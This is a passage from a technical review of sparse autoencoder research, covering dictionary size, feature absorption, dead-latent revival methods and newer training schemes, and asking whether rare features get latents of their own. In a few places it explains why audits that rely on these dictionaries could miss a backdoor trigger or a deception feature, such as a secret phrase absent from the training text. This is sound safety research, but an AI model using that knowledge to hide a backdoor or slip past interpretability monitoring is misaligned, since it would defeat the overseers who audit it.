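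The extrapolation also extends 85-fold beyond the largest dictionary, from data spanning only an 11-fold range. It applies only to concepts that occur in the training text. A secret phrase that never appears there has a frequency of zero, so under this rule no number of latents would be enough.

### Where the added latents go

A larger dictionary can cover new features or describe the old ones in more detail, and Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionaries did both. The 1M dictionary's San Francisco latent split into eleven as dictionary size increased, and the 4M and 34M dictionaries had a group of earthquake latents that resembled nothing in the 1M dictionary.

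In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask found a way to count how many latents in a larger dictionary add new information and how many repeat what a smaller dictionary covers. They took latents one at a time from a 1,536-latent dictionary for GPT-2 Small and inserted each into a 768-latent dictionary for the same layer. If a latent adds information that the smaller dictionary lacked, the squared error falls. If the smaller dictionary already covers that information, the reconstruction includes it twice, and the error usually rises. They also compared decoder directions, and called a latent novel if its cosine similarity with every latent in the smaller dictionary was at most 0.7.

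| Latents from the larger dictionary | Lower the error | Raise the error |
|---|---|---|
| Novel (657) | 628 | 29 |
| Similar to an existing latent (879) | 281 | 598 |

Novel latents make up 43% of the larger dictionary here, somewhat more than the 35% that Bussmann and Leask give as their main figure. The larger dictionary has only 768 more latents than the smaller one, so the 657 novel latents could account for most of the increase. At this small scale, doubling the dictionary mostly added new information. Inserting all 657 novel latents together lowered the error by almost 10%, about half the difference between the two dictionaries. The 0.7 cutoff is somewhat arbitrary and may undercount the new information, since 281 of the "similar" latents also lowered the error.

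In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) extended the method through four doublings, from 768 to 12,288 latents. Novel latents lowered the error on average at every stage, so each smaller dictionary lacked something the next one had.

However, a novel latent need not represent a rare concept. One of Bussmann and Leask's examples responds to the everyday phrase "make sure". The closest latent in the smaller dictionary responds to words such as "suggest" and "note", and its cosine similarity to the novel latent is only 0.35. A dictionary of 768 latents lacks latents for many common concepts, and according to the allocation argument, extra latents should go to the most common of these first. The stitching experiments are consistent with this prediction but do not test it, because they sort latents by novelty rather than firing frequency.

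A latent that rarely fires doesn't necessarily represent a rare feature. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can use six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, so two fire for a blue square. A larger dictionary can use nine, one for each combination, so only one fires at a time, which lowers the sparsity penalty. If all combinations are equally common, each latent in the larger dictionary fires on a ninth of inputs instead of a third, but the dictionary captures nothing new about the network.

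To look for such combinations in real dictionaries, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. A latent for Einstein broke down into directions for scientists, Germany and famous people, among others. An Einstein latent would count as a success in Templeton and colleagues' test even if it only combined common features that a much smaller dictionary already had. Some of the improvement between 1M and 34M latents could come from such combinations. A combined latent may still be useful to an auditor, who would otherwise have to notice that several general latents were firing together.

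Bussmann and Leask also built a dictionary by going from the smallest dictionary to the largest and adding only latents that were novel relative to those already collected. After they retrained its decoder, a version with 40,214 latents had a lower reconstruction error than an ordinary dictionary with 98,304. This suggests that many of the ordinary dictionary's latents were refinements. The comparison is uneven, though, because the assembled dictionaries have more latents active per token. One with about 10,500 latents averaged 110 active, against 44 in an ordinary dictionary of similar size. A commenter on the post points out that a dictionary of any one size will split some features too finely and still miss others that are too rare.

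### Absorption in larger dictionaries

Larger dictionaries also have more absorption, in which a specific latent fires in place of a general one. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds of open ones, and the rate was higher in wider and sparser dictionaries. They probably underestimated the rate, because they counted only cases where none of the general latents fired and a single other latent clearly dominated.

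Their toy experiment shows why adding latents does not fix the problem. They trained a dictionary of four latents on data with four features, enough for one latent per feature. When the features were independent, the dictionary recovered all of them perfectly. Then they let the second feature occur only when the first was also present. The first latent stopped firing on inputs that contained both features, and the second latent's decoder direction came to include both. Representing the two features with one latent lowered the sparsity penalty without hurting the reconstruction.

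Absorption requires a latent for the specific case, so a feature too rare to have its own latent can't create this kind of gap in a general latent. Once the dictionary is large enough to give the rare feature a latent, the general latent may stop firing on it. A larger dictionary therefore gives an auditor more specific latents but makes the general ones less reliable. If the auditor is monitoring a general latent for deception and nobody has labelled the specific one, a smaller dictionary might work better.

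### Could common features use up the latents?

Common features with several dimensions could take up many latents only if extra latents kept lowering the loss on them, as in the simulation by Michaud and colleagues. The most extreme shapes they trained dictionaries on were hollow higher-dimensional spheres, where the loss was still falling very slowly at 10,000 latents. This continued fall depended on the feature always having the same strength, which they consider less realistic.

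Their check for near-duplicate latents supports the same conclusion. In some Gemma Scope dictionaries, between 10 and 100 latents had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with their nearest neighbour. Even 100 would be less than 0.04% of the 262,000 latents in the dictionary they examined most closely. Many of the near-duplicates that were alive responded to single digits or letters, so the dictionary may at some point have started to cover a common multidimensional feature with them.

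Results for an image model, Inception-v1, were less reassuring, since a meaningful fraction of its latents had near-duplicates. Those could be simple copies, because the L1 penalty does little to prevent a dictionary from learning the same latent twice. The check can also miss latents that cover a shape with many dimensions, since these can lie too far apart to look like duplicates. Still, there is little sign so far that language-model dictionaries waste much of their size this way.

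### What reconstruction error shows about unseen features

Much of what a dictionary misses ends up in its reconstruction error, so the error is a natural place to look for missing features. Engels and colleagues compared the errors on the same text of Gemma Scope dictionaries ranging from about 16,000 to a million latents. They could predict a larger dictionary's squared error on each token well by multiplying a smaller dictionary's error by a single constant. Larger dictionaries have smaller errors overall, but their errors are mostly high on the same passages.

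Engels and colleagues then estimated how much of the error comes from features that a larger dictionary would learn. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, they fitted the share of variance that a dictionary of $W$ latents leaves unexplained:

$$0.186 + 2.708\,W^{-0.317}$$

The second term, which they attribute to absent features, is about 12% of the variance at 16,384 latents and about 3% at a million. The constant 18.6% would remain at any dictionary size. About two thirds of it is error that they could not predict with a linear map from the activation, and this part seems to contain fewer unlearned features. The split assumes that the trends they observed continue in dictionaries larger than any they tested.

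Despite the 3% figure, a dictionary of a million latents could still be missing an enormous number of features, because rare features can account for a tiny share of the variance. Suppose the network has another million features, each active on one token in a billion and each responsible for 5% of the activation's variance when active. On average, one of them would be active every thousand tokens. Leaving out all million would add only 0.005% to the unexplained variance, far too little to show up in a fitted curve.

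The sample was also too small to contain most very rare features. Engels and colleagues used about 247,000 activations, so a feature with a frequency of $10^{-7}$ had roughly a 1 in 40 chance of appearing even once. Their results are informative about structure that dictionaries miss in ordinary text. To see a rare feature in the error, researchers would have to include inputs that contain it, so they would need to know roughly what to look for.

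### Recent evidence on training data

Most of the studies so far varied the number of latents. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, varied the amount of training data instead. They trained dictionaries on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference trained on 500 million. They paired every latent with a counterpart in the reference, first by encoder weights and then by decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if both methods chose the same counterpart and both cosine similarities were above 0.7. These are the shares for Gemma 2 2B, where BatchTopK is a version of TopK that limits active latents per batch instead of per token:

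| Training tokens | BatchTopK latents shared | ReLU latents shared |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

At 25 million tokens, reconstruction was close to the reference, but most latents still did not match. A dictionary can reach a good average error long before its individual latents settle, as expected if many features contribute little to that error.

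This is only indirect evidence about rare features because the percentages average over all latents. By the one-over-latents rule, the rarest concepts that a dictionary of 16,384 latents covers would appear about 300 times in 5 million tokens, which may be too few for a latent to converge. Alternatively, the dictionaries may have found different solutions that work about equally well. Ghosh and colleagues cite earlier work in which dictionaries that differed only in their random starting point learned substantially different latents from the same data, so more data might never bring the match close to 100%.

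Ghosh and colleagues also tried choosing more varied data by repeatedly adding the activation farthest from those already selected. A language model could then explain the latents better in 79% of comparisons, but reconstruction got worse. With the smallest budget, the selected activations were almost 29% larger than average for Gemma 2 2B. A large activation doesn't necessarily contain a rare concept, so this result doesn't show that varied data helps with rare features.

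### Evidence from labelled images

Images with human labels allow a more direct check of which concepts have latents. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 latents on the outputs of two image models, CLIP and DINOv2. They compared the latents with labels for 312 attributes of birds, such as leg colour, and for 80 kinds of object in everyday scenes. They searched for the single latent, or group of up to three, that best matched each label, then subtracted from its score the score an untrained dictionary achieved by chance.

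With CLIP, all four types of SAE stayed well below supervised probes. More latents did not reliably help. On the bird photos, BatchTopK matched the labels best at 512 latents and Matryoshka, a nested design, at 256, and both got worse with more. TopK improved up to 2,048 latents, and JumpReLU was still improving at 4,096.

Klotz and colleagues also edited photos to change one attribute, for example from a plain breast to a spotted one, and checked whether the matching latents switched on or off as they should. Larger TopK dictionaries did much worse on this test, even though their latents matched the labels better. Some of those matches were probably coincidences, which become more likely as the number of latents grows.

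This evidence is weak for rare concepts. The scores are averages over all the labels, and a bird photo has about 32 of the 312 attributes, so the average attribute appears in about a tenth of the photos. A concept at the 34M dictionary's threshold appears in fewer than one in ten million tokens. Photos and tokens are different units, but the frequencies are so far apart that the image results mainly show that dictionaries can lack clean latents even for common concepts.

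## Dead latents and whether reviving them recovers rare features

Enlarging a dictionary helps only if the new latents fire. After Templeton and colleagues trained their dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, about 2% of the latents in the 1M dictionary were dead, 35% in the 4M and 65% in the 34M, which left only about 12 million alive in the largest. By the one-over-latents rule, reviving the other 22 million would lower the frequency threshold from roughly 85 mentions per billion tokens to 30. Researchers have since become much better at keeping latents alive, but few experiments have tested whether this gives rare concepts their own latents.

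### How a latent dies

A latent learns only from tokens on which it fires. With the reconstruction error written as $e = x - \hat{x}$, the gradients of the squared error for latent $i$ on one token are

$$\frac{\partial \|e\|^2}{\partial d_i} = -2 f_i\, e, \qquad \frac{\partial \|e\|^2}{\partial w_i} = \begin{cases} -2\,(d_i \cdot e)\, x & \text{if } f_i > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

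A latent's weights receive no gradient when its activation $f_i$ is zero. A latent that is inactive on every token therefore doesn't change, and it can fire again only if other parts of the dictionary change. Bricken and colleagues saw more dead latents with high learning rates, small batches, repetitive data and long training.

Some latents are dead before training begins. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained the same TopK design on many kinds of model. Almost no latents were dead for GPT-2, a small language model, but over 70% were for AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. AlphaFold3's average activation is very large compared with the variation between tokens. Each latent starts with a random direction, and if that direction points away from the average, the latent's value is negative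 on every input. Let $\gamma$ be the size of the average activation divided by the size of the typical variation. The predicted share of latents that no input can switch on is

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $C$ is about 4.26 for a test on 100,000 samples. At $\gamma = 1$ this is about one latent in 100,000. At $\gamma = 15$, roughly AlphaFold3's value, it is 39%. TopK dictionaries lose further latents that are positive but never rank among the $k$ largest.

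Latents of this kind die because they start in an unlucky direction, whether or not the dictionary still lacks latents for rare concepts. Unlucky starting directions probably don't explain most of the dead latents for Claude 3 Sonnet, since Simon and colleagues trained dictionaries without dead latents for every language model they tried, though at much smaller sizes.

### How long a silence counts as death

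No test can show that a latent will never fire. Researchers count the latents that stayed silent over some number of tokens, and that number varies a great deal. *Llama Scope* (2024), a collection of dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B, uses 100,000 tokens. Templeton and colleagues used 10 million, and Bricken and colleagues used 12,500 training steps, or about 102 million activations. If a latent fires independently on a share $p$ of tokens, its chance of staying silent for $T$ tokens is $(1-p)^T \approx e^{-pT}$:

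| Tokens checked | Fires once in 100,000 | Once in 10 million | Once in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 37% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 10 million | about 0% | 37% | 99% |
| 102 million | about 0% | under 0.01% | 90% |

A working latent for a once-in-a-billion concept would look dead in 99% of tests on 10 million tokens. Seeing it fire with 95% probability would take about 3 billion tokens. Real mentions of a rare concept also cluster in a few documents, so the gaps between clusters are longer than they would be if the mentions were spread randomly. *Llama Scope* accepts about 10% inactive latents as normal and describes them as a mixture of "ultra-rare features and potential training failures". Some of the 22 million "dead" latents for Claude 3 Sonnet could also represent rare features, but the test cannot show how many.

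*Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025) uses an even stricter cutoff, calling a latent "almost dead" if it fires on fewer than one token in 100,000. That rate is over 100 times the frequency at which concepts had an even chance of having a latent in the 34M dictionary.

### Resampling, ghost gradients and the auxiliary loss

Bricken and colleagues dealt with dead latents by resampling them, which means overwriting their weights. They did this four times in the first 100,000 of a million training steps:

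1. Find every latent that has not fired in the previous 12,500 steps.
2. Compute the dictionary's loss on 819,200 random inputs.
3. For each dead latent, draw one of those inputs, with probability proportional to the square of its loss.
4. Point the latent's decoder and encoder at that input's activation. Make the encoder weights a fifth of the usual length and set the encoder bias to zero, so that the latent fires only weakly at first.
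5. Reset the optimizer's running averages for the changed weights.

Resampling lowered the loss and produced more latents that were probably interpretable, but it caused spikes in the loss, and resampling too often made training diverge.

Drawing inputs with probability proportional to squared loss should favour rare features, because the dictionary reconstructs them badly. But an input containing the feature must first be in the sample. A feature with a frequency of $10^{-7}$ has about an 8% chance of appearing among 819,200 inputs. If it appears once, with ten times the loss of every other input, each dead latent has about a 1 in 8,200 chance of drawing it. With 1,000 dead latents, the overall chance that the feature appears and at least one latent is reset to point at it is about 1% per round.

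In January 2024, Adam Jermyn and Adly Templeton of Anthropic proposed ghost gradients, which add a term to the loss instead of overwriting weights. The method runs the latents that have been silent for 2 million tokens separately, with an exponential function in place of the ReLU, so that every dead latent has a positive value and receives a gradient. It scales their combined output to half the size of the reconstruction error and penalizes the difference between that scaled output and the error, which pushes the dead latents towards explaining what the live ones miss. Often no dead latents remained. The method roughly doubled compute, but Jermyn and Templeton thought it could be worthwhile because very large dictionaries could easily have more than half their latents dead even with resampling.

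Anthropic's team soon dropped ghost gradients. In February, Tom Conerly reported on the team's research site, the Transformer Circuits Thread, that a bug had applied ghost gradients to every latent at the start of training, and that fixing the bug made the results worse. The method helped a lot on one-layer models but made little difference on larger ones. According to the site's March update, other changes to training had superseded several earlier interventions. By the April update, the team used neither resampling nor ghost gradients, because fewer than 1% of latents were dead at the end of training. Templeton and colleagues cite that April recipe as the fuller description of their own method, yet 65% of the latents in their largest dictionary were dead, so a low death rate in one dictionary evidently does not guarantee a low rate in a much larger one.

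OpenAI's approach, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) describe in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, is now in wide use. It has two main parts. The first is to start each latent's encoder parallel to its decoder, so that the latent initially adds back the same direction it detects. The second is an auxiliary loss called AuxK. Latents that have been silent for 10 million tokens count as dead, and on each token the dead latents with the largest values, typically 512 of them, produce their own reconstruction $\hat{e}$ of the error $e$. The full loss is

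$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \alpha\,\|e - \hat{e}\|^2$$

with $\alpha$ usually 1/32. This adds only about 10% to the computing cost. Without either measure, up to 90% of latents died in tests on GPT-2 with 2 million latents. With both, only 7% died in a dictionary of 16 million latents for GPT-4. That leaves roughly 15 million alive, more than in the 34M dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, although the two language models are different.

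AuxK does not always revive dead latents. Simon and colleagues point out that it sets negative values to zero before reconstructing the error, so it sends no gradient to latents whose values are always negative. It mainly helps latents that are positive but lose the competition for the top $k$ places. In their worst cases, at least 75% of latents stayed dead. Their remedy is to subtract the average activation as soon as training starts, which cut the share of latents dead at that point from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3. Bricken and colleagues and Gao and colleagues had already used versions of this step, but later work often left it out.

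Revival methods can also damage the latents that an auditor most wants. If a latent for a very rare concept doesn't activate for 10 million tokens, AuxK starts adjusting it to fit the reconstruction errors on the current batch. Gao and colleagues note that this makes a frequency of $10^{-7}$ "in some sense the minimum density", although AuxK's small coefficient may let some latents remain below it. Resampling is more drastic, since it would overwrite a latent for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens about 90% of the time. In Bricken and colleagues' schedule, however, the last resampling came a tenth of the way through training, so latents that learned rare concepts later were safe from it.

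### The ultra-low-frequency cluster

Some latents fire just often enough to count as alive but have no recognisable meaning. When Bricken and colleagues plotted how often their latents fired, many of the histograms had two peaks, near $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-7}$ in one dictionary. Almost all the latents in the higher-frequency peak were interpretable, and almost none in the lower-frequency peak were. A good latent for a rare concept could also have a frequency of $10^{-7}$, so the lower-frequency peak might include latents for rare concepts that nobody had recognised.

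Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher outside Anthropic, replicated Bricken and colleagues' work on another one-layer model and summarised his results in a comment published with their paper. His dictionary had no dead latents, but more than half of its latents fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. The encoder weights of these rarely firing latents nearly all pointed the same way, and on one input 95% of them fired at once. This is evidence against the idea that they represent many different rare concepts, because such latents would fire on different inputs.

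Bricken and colleagues consider the cluster an artefact of training, and they found that longer training killed more of its latents. The remaining latents may be on their way to dying. Whenever a useless latent fires, the sparsity penalty pushes it to fire less, so how often it fires reflects how far this process has gone. But this does not explain why Nanda found the same shared direction from different random starting points, which suggests that the direction reflects something real in the language model. Nanda could not work out what it meant, and forcing a new dictionary to avoid it produced another cluster around a different direction.

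Later results also suggest that the cluster is an artefact. Gao and colleagues saw no second peak in their dictionaries, so the cluster probably depends on the training method, although their sample of 15 million tokens was too small to reveal much about frequencies far below $10^{-7}$. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that many "dead" latents in dictionaries trained on their artificial benchmark still fired occasionally, but far too rarely to represent any of its features. The rarest feature is active on about five samples in 10,000. They suspect that training had settled into a poor solution.

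Even so, an auditor should not discard latents just because they rarely fire. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) found no correlation between firing frequency and interpretability. One of its clearest latents, for a raised half of the diaphragm, fired on only 159 of 500,000 samples, though that is still thousands of times as often as once in ten million. Checking whether latents share an encoder direction and fire together would be a better way to recognise a cluster like Nanda's than filtering by frequency alone.

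### What the revived latents represent

There is good evidence that preventing latents from dying improves reconstruction. Gao and colleagues found substantially higher error when many latents were dead. But lower average error is little evidence that a dictionary has recovered rare concepts, because they contribute almost nothing to that average.

AuxK is biased towards common features, as the main loss is, because both average squared error over tokens. A revived latent should therefore behave like any other added latent, and either learn the missing feature that most reduces the error or add detail to a common concept. If the dictionary already covers the common features, the next ones it learns will be somewhat rarer, but probably not as rare as a backdoor trigger.

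The best evidence on concepts comes from Simon and colleagues' tests on ESM3, a protein model whose ordinary dictionaries had about 75% dead latents. They counted how many of 187 known biological concepts had a latent that detected them with an F1 score above 0.7:

| Latents | Ordinary dictionary | Average activation subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 61 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 69 | 121 |
| 8,192 | 73 | 127 |

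Subtracting the average yielded 39 more concepts at the smallest dictionary size, whereas quadrupling the ordinary dictionary yielded only 12 more. Live latents can clearly add concepts, but the counts don't separate common concepts from rare ones, and with so few working latents the ordinary dictionaries had probably missed many common ones. The experiment also kept latents from dying in the first place instead of reviving dead ones.

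A dictionary with fewer dead latents does not always find more concepts. Another way of rescaling ESM3's activations reduced the share of dead latents to about 20%, but the dictionary found fewer concepts than the ordinary one. In artificial data, Vafaii and colleagues found that a method with only two dead latents recovered features less well than their method, BeFOND, which had almost none.

MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, trained dictionaries with AuxK on GraphCast, a weather-forecasting model. They looked for latents that detect tropical cyclones, a moderately rare concept present at about one in 10,000 points on the model's grid. The best latent had an F1 score of 0.48, against 0.01 for the best single neuron. Dictionaries of 2,048 and 4,096 latents did better than those of 8,192 and 16,384. MacMillan and Ouellette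 suspect that the larger ones split cyclones into regional types, in which case the extra latents added detail to a concept the smaller ones already had. But in some of the sparser dictionaries, AuxK never revived all the latents, and the study did not compare training with and without revival.

There is therefore little direct evidence that reviving latents recovers rare concepts. Testing this properly would require training pairs of dictionaries on the same language-model activations, with and without revival, and comparing how many concepts of each frequency have latents. None of these studies did that. Revival also cannot help with a trigger that never appears in the dictionary's training text, because resampling would have no triggered inputs to draw and AuxK would have no reconstruction error from triggered inputs to model.

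## Training methods that give rare features more weight

Even a dictionary with no dead latents uses its latents for whatever lowers average error the most. Some newer methods change the training so that rare features count for more. BeFOND, which Vafaii and colleagues derived from the natural gradient, enlarges the updates to rarely used latents. This makes rare features faster to learn, but it doesn't change which dictionary has the lowest loss, so it can't help a rare feature that is left out because there are too few latents. Tilted risk minimisation changes which dictionary is best by giving more weight to the inputs that the dictionary reconstructs worst.

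### Artificial data with known features

Nobody has a complete list of a language model's features, so researchers often test new methods on artificial activations first. *SynthSAEBench*, the benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. It generates each activation in four steps:

1. Draw a random number for every feature, with slight correlations between features, and switch on those whose number exceeds a threshold. The thresholds make the firing frequencies follow a power law, from 0.4 for the most common feature down to 0.0005.
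2. Switch off any specific feature whose general feature is off. If several specific features under the same general one are on, keep only one of them.
3. Give each active feature a random strength, typically between 4 and 5.
4. Add up the directions of the active features, scaled by their strengths, plus a constant offset.

About 34 features are active at a time. The average cosine similarity between a feature and its closest neighbour is 0.15. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would overlap about this much in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B.

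The benchmark scores a dictionary in two main ways. For direction recovery, it pairs latents with true features one to one so that their total cosine similarity is as high as possible, then reports the average similarity. For detection, it treats each latent as a detector of the feature it matches best and computes an F1 score.

In the standard test, with 4,096 latents and 200 million training activations, the best SAE was a Matryoshka SAE, with an F1 of about 0.88. A Matryoshka SAE trains nested dictionaries together, so its first 128 latents must reconstruct the activation as well as they can alone, as must its first 512, and so on. Supervised probes averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the SAEs fell short even though every feature in the data is a simple direction, as the method assumes.

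However, the standard test is a poor measure of how well a dictionary captures rare features. Both scores average over the latents, so a feature without a latent doesn't lower them. At least 12,288 of the features can't have a latent of their own.

### Ordinary SAEs on the rarest quarter

Vafaii and colleagues used the same data with 16,384 latents, one for each feature, and computed a separate F1 score for the rarest quarter of the features. They first trained ordinary SAEs with standard recipes. They then tried recipes that did more to prevent dead latents, lowered the learning rate towards the end of training and used a different number of active latents.

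| SAE type | Rare F1, standard recipe | Dead latents | Rare F1, improved recipe | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 0.19 | 8,092 | 0.73 | 367 |
| BatchTopK | 0.30 | 1,672 | 0.59 | 504 |
| Matryoshka | 0.41 | 5,159 | 0.85 | 495 |

The figures for the standard recipes are averages over three runs, and those for the improved recipes come from one run each. The comparison gives better evidence that keeping latents alive can help with rare features than any of the language-model experiments do. But the improved recipes changed several things at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of keeping latents alive. Dead latents also can't explain all of the differences, because the improved BatchTopK and Matryoshka dictionaries had about the same number of them but very different scores.

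The improved BatchTopK recipe used MinFire, which first lets every latent fire on the input in the batch where it responds most strongly, provided the response is positive. It then fills the rest of the batch's quota of active latents in the usual way. The improved JumpReLU and Matryoshka recipes used resampling instead. The Matryoshka recipe reset latents that had not fired for 100 updates, or about 100,000 inputs. This works on the benchmark because even the rarest feature should appear about 50 times in that many inputs, but the same rule would repeatedly reset latents for much rarer features.

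Matching Pursuit, which picks latents one at a time, scored 0.82 on the rarest quarter of features without any of these changes, higher than its average of 0.78 over all features. Rarity in itself is evidently not much of an obstacle at these frequencies, since even the rarest feature appears about 100,000 times in 200 million training inputs. Matching Pursuit recovered features poorly in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's narrower dictionaries, so the ranking of methods depends heavily on whether there are enough latents.

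### How BeFOND works

BeFOND differs from an ordinary SAE both in how it decides which latents are active and in how it updates their directions. It has no encoder. Each latent is either on or off, and the method starts from an estimate of how often each one is on, then revises the probabilities over several rounds. If $r_j$ is the current probability that latent $j$ is on, the evidence for latent $i$ is, leaving out the noise scale,

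$$d_i \cdot x \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\|d_i\|^2 \;-\; \sum_{j \ne i} (d_i \cdot d_j)\, r_j$$

The first two terms measure how well the latent's direction fits the activation. The sum subtracts whatever the other latents already explain.

The toy dictionary shows why this helps with rare features. Suppose the secret feature overlaps with France. Its latent adds (0, 0.9, −1.2) when it is on, and the France latent adds (0, 1.5, 0). On the ordinary "Paris" activation, (2.0, 1.5, 0.1), the first two terms for the secret latent come to 1.23 − 1.125, or about 0.1, which slightly favours the secret phrase. Once the method has determined that France is present, it subtracts 1.35, and the evidence falls to about −1.2. Ruling out such false alarms matters more for rare features than for common ones, because even a few wrong firings per million tokens can cancel the benefit of a very rare latent.

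In Vafaii and colleagues' wet lawn example, the correct probability that the sprinkler was on is 29% when the roof is ambiguous and 3% when the roof is wet. BeFOND's estimate fell from 23% to 2%. The estimate from the best encoder that uses one weighted sum per latent fell only from 14% to 6%.

A rare latent has a low initial probability on each input, which could keep it off even when its feature is present. BeFOND therefore starts each round from the probabilities revised in the previous one, so the initial estimate matters less as evidence builds up.

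After the last round, the method updates the decoder, dividing out how often each latent is active and how often latents are active together. Under the conditions of Theorem 4.2, this lets the method learn rare and common latents equally fast.

### BeFOND's scores on rare features

With one latent per feature, BeFOND scored 0.95 on the rarest quarter of features and 0.97 on all features. Its direction recovery was 0.90, compared with 0.86 for the best improved SAE. Across three runs, it had at most one dead latent.

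Vafaii and colleagues tested the two parts of the method separately. To test the inference, they removed the term that subtracts what other latents explain. In a 256-dimensional version of the benchmark, where features overlap heavily, direction recovery for a dictionary of 4,096 latents was 0.28 without the term and 0.69 with it.

To test the learning rule, they replaced the natural gradient with the ordinary one, either for learning only or for both inference and learning. After 100,000 updates, both versions scored below 0.28 on rare features, which the full method reached after 1,000. But they tuned each version separately, so learning rates and other settings differ too. They didn't report a version with ordinary inference and natural-gradient learning.

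Another of their comparison methods, which also revises its latents over many rounds but trains its decoder with Adam, scored 0.73 on rare features. The theory predicts this ordering. Firing frequencies in the benchmark span a factor of 800, so the slowest direction to learn should take at least 800 times as long as the fastest under the ordinary gradient, and at least 28 times as long under idealised Adam. The natural gradient should remove the gap. However, the Adam version differs from BeFOND in other ways, and it had about 570 dead latents.

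These results come from favourable conditions. The dictionary had enough latents for every feature, so rare features didn't have to compete with common ones for latents. BeFOND also trained on batches of 2,048 inputs, which contain even the rarest feature about once on average. The natural gradient can enlarge a small update, but there is no update to enlarge when a batch doesn't contain the feature, and a feature with frequency $10^{-7}$ would be missing from almost every batch. Nobody has shown that the rare-feature scores would be as good at such frequencies.

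### BeFOND on Gemma 2 2B

Vafaii and colleagues also trained BeFOND on activations from the middle of Gemma 2 2B, using 50 million tokens and dictionaries of 16,384 to 524,288 latents. They measured how accurately the best single latent detects a concept, averaged over 113 classification tasks. They also ran RAVEL, an editing test that checks whether changing some latents alters one attribute of an entity, such as the country a city is in, without altering its other attributes.

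| Method | Detection, 16k latents | Detection, 524k | Editing, 16k | Editing, 524k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.767 | 0.773 | 0.729 | 0.748 |
| Matryoshka | 0.768 | 0.774 | 0.731 | 0.743 |
| Gemma Scope | 0.773 | 0.774 | 0.749 | 0.756 |
| BeFOND | 0.771 | 0.789 | 0.786 | 0.827 |

BeFOND improved more than the others as the dictionaries grew. Its lead is substantial in editing but small in detection even at the largest size.

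Neither test measures rare features directly. BeFOND's improvement with size could come from rarer concepts or from cleaner latents for common ones. The detection test seems particularly insensitive to rare features. BatchTopK, trained on 50 million tokens, matched the detection score of the Gemma Scope dictionary with 524,288 latents, which was trained on 8 billion. If 160 times as much text makes no difference to the score, the test probably depends on concepts common enough to learn from a small sample. Vafaii and colleagues point out that BeFOND matched the same Gemma Scope dictionary after about 6 million tokens, but for the same reason this doesn't show that it learns rare features from so little text. A feature with frequency $10^{-7}$ would appear about five times in their whole 50-million-token training set.

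BeFOND is also slow to train, taking 12 to 14 times as long as BatchTopK on the same number of tokens. With 524,288 latents, a million tokens took 989 seconds on eight Nvidia H200 processors, against 70 seconds for BatchTopK. At these speeds, 8 billion tokens would take about three months with BeFOND and six and a half days with BatchTopK. If rare features need that much text no matter how efficient the learning rule is, the extra training time is a serious drawback. Keeping the ordinary encoder and correcting only the decoder updates might be faster. Vafaii and colleagues cite a 2026 method by Picozzi that does something similar for TopK dictionaries.

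### Tilted risk minimisation

An alternative is to change the loss. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, trained SAEs with tilted empirical risk minimisation, an existing technique for making a model do better on its worst cases. For a batch of $N$ inputs with ordinary SAE losses $L_1, \dots, L_N$, the tilted loss is

$$\tilde{L}(t) = \frac{1}{t}\,\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\,t L_i}\right)$$

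The tilt $t$ controls how much the worst inputs count. As $t$ approaches zero, the formula becomes the ordinary average, and as $t$ grows it approaches the largest loss in the batch. Differentiating it gives a weighted average of the gradients for the individual inputs, with weights

$$w_i = \frac{e^{\,t L_i}}{\sum_j e^{\,t L_j}}$$

If nine inputs in a batch of ten have a loss of 1 and the tenth has a loss of 5, ordinary training gives each input a weight of 10%. At a tilt of 1, the badly reconstructed input contributes $e^5 \approx 148$ to the sum and the other nine contribute a total of $9e \approx 24$, so its weight rises to about 86%. At a tilt of 2, its weight is 99.7%.

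In the allocation argument, a dedicated latent reduces the average loss in proportion to its feature's frequency. If training instead minimised the largest loss over all the data, frequency would not matter, and the latents would go to the strongest features, however rare they were.

In practice, training uses the largest loss in each batch, so a feature's frequency still matters. Muhamed and colleagues used batches of 4,096 tokens for their main experiments, and a feature with frequency $10^{-7}$ appears in about one such batch in 2,400. If the input containing it always had the largest loss, it would determine about one update in 2,400. That is up to 4,096 times the weight it has in ordinary training, but still very little compared with features that appear in every batch.

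### Results on TinyStories and physics text

Muhamed and colleagues first tried the method on a language model with a million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. They trained two dictionaries of 64 latents each, one in the ordinary way and one with a tilt of $10^9$, which is so large that in effect only the input with the largest error in each batch counts. Tilting reduced the largest errors and the errors on rare words, but slightly increased the average error.

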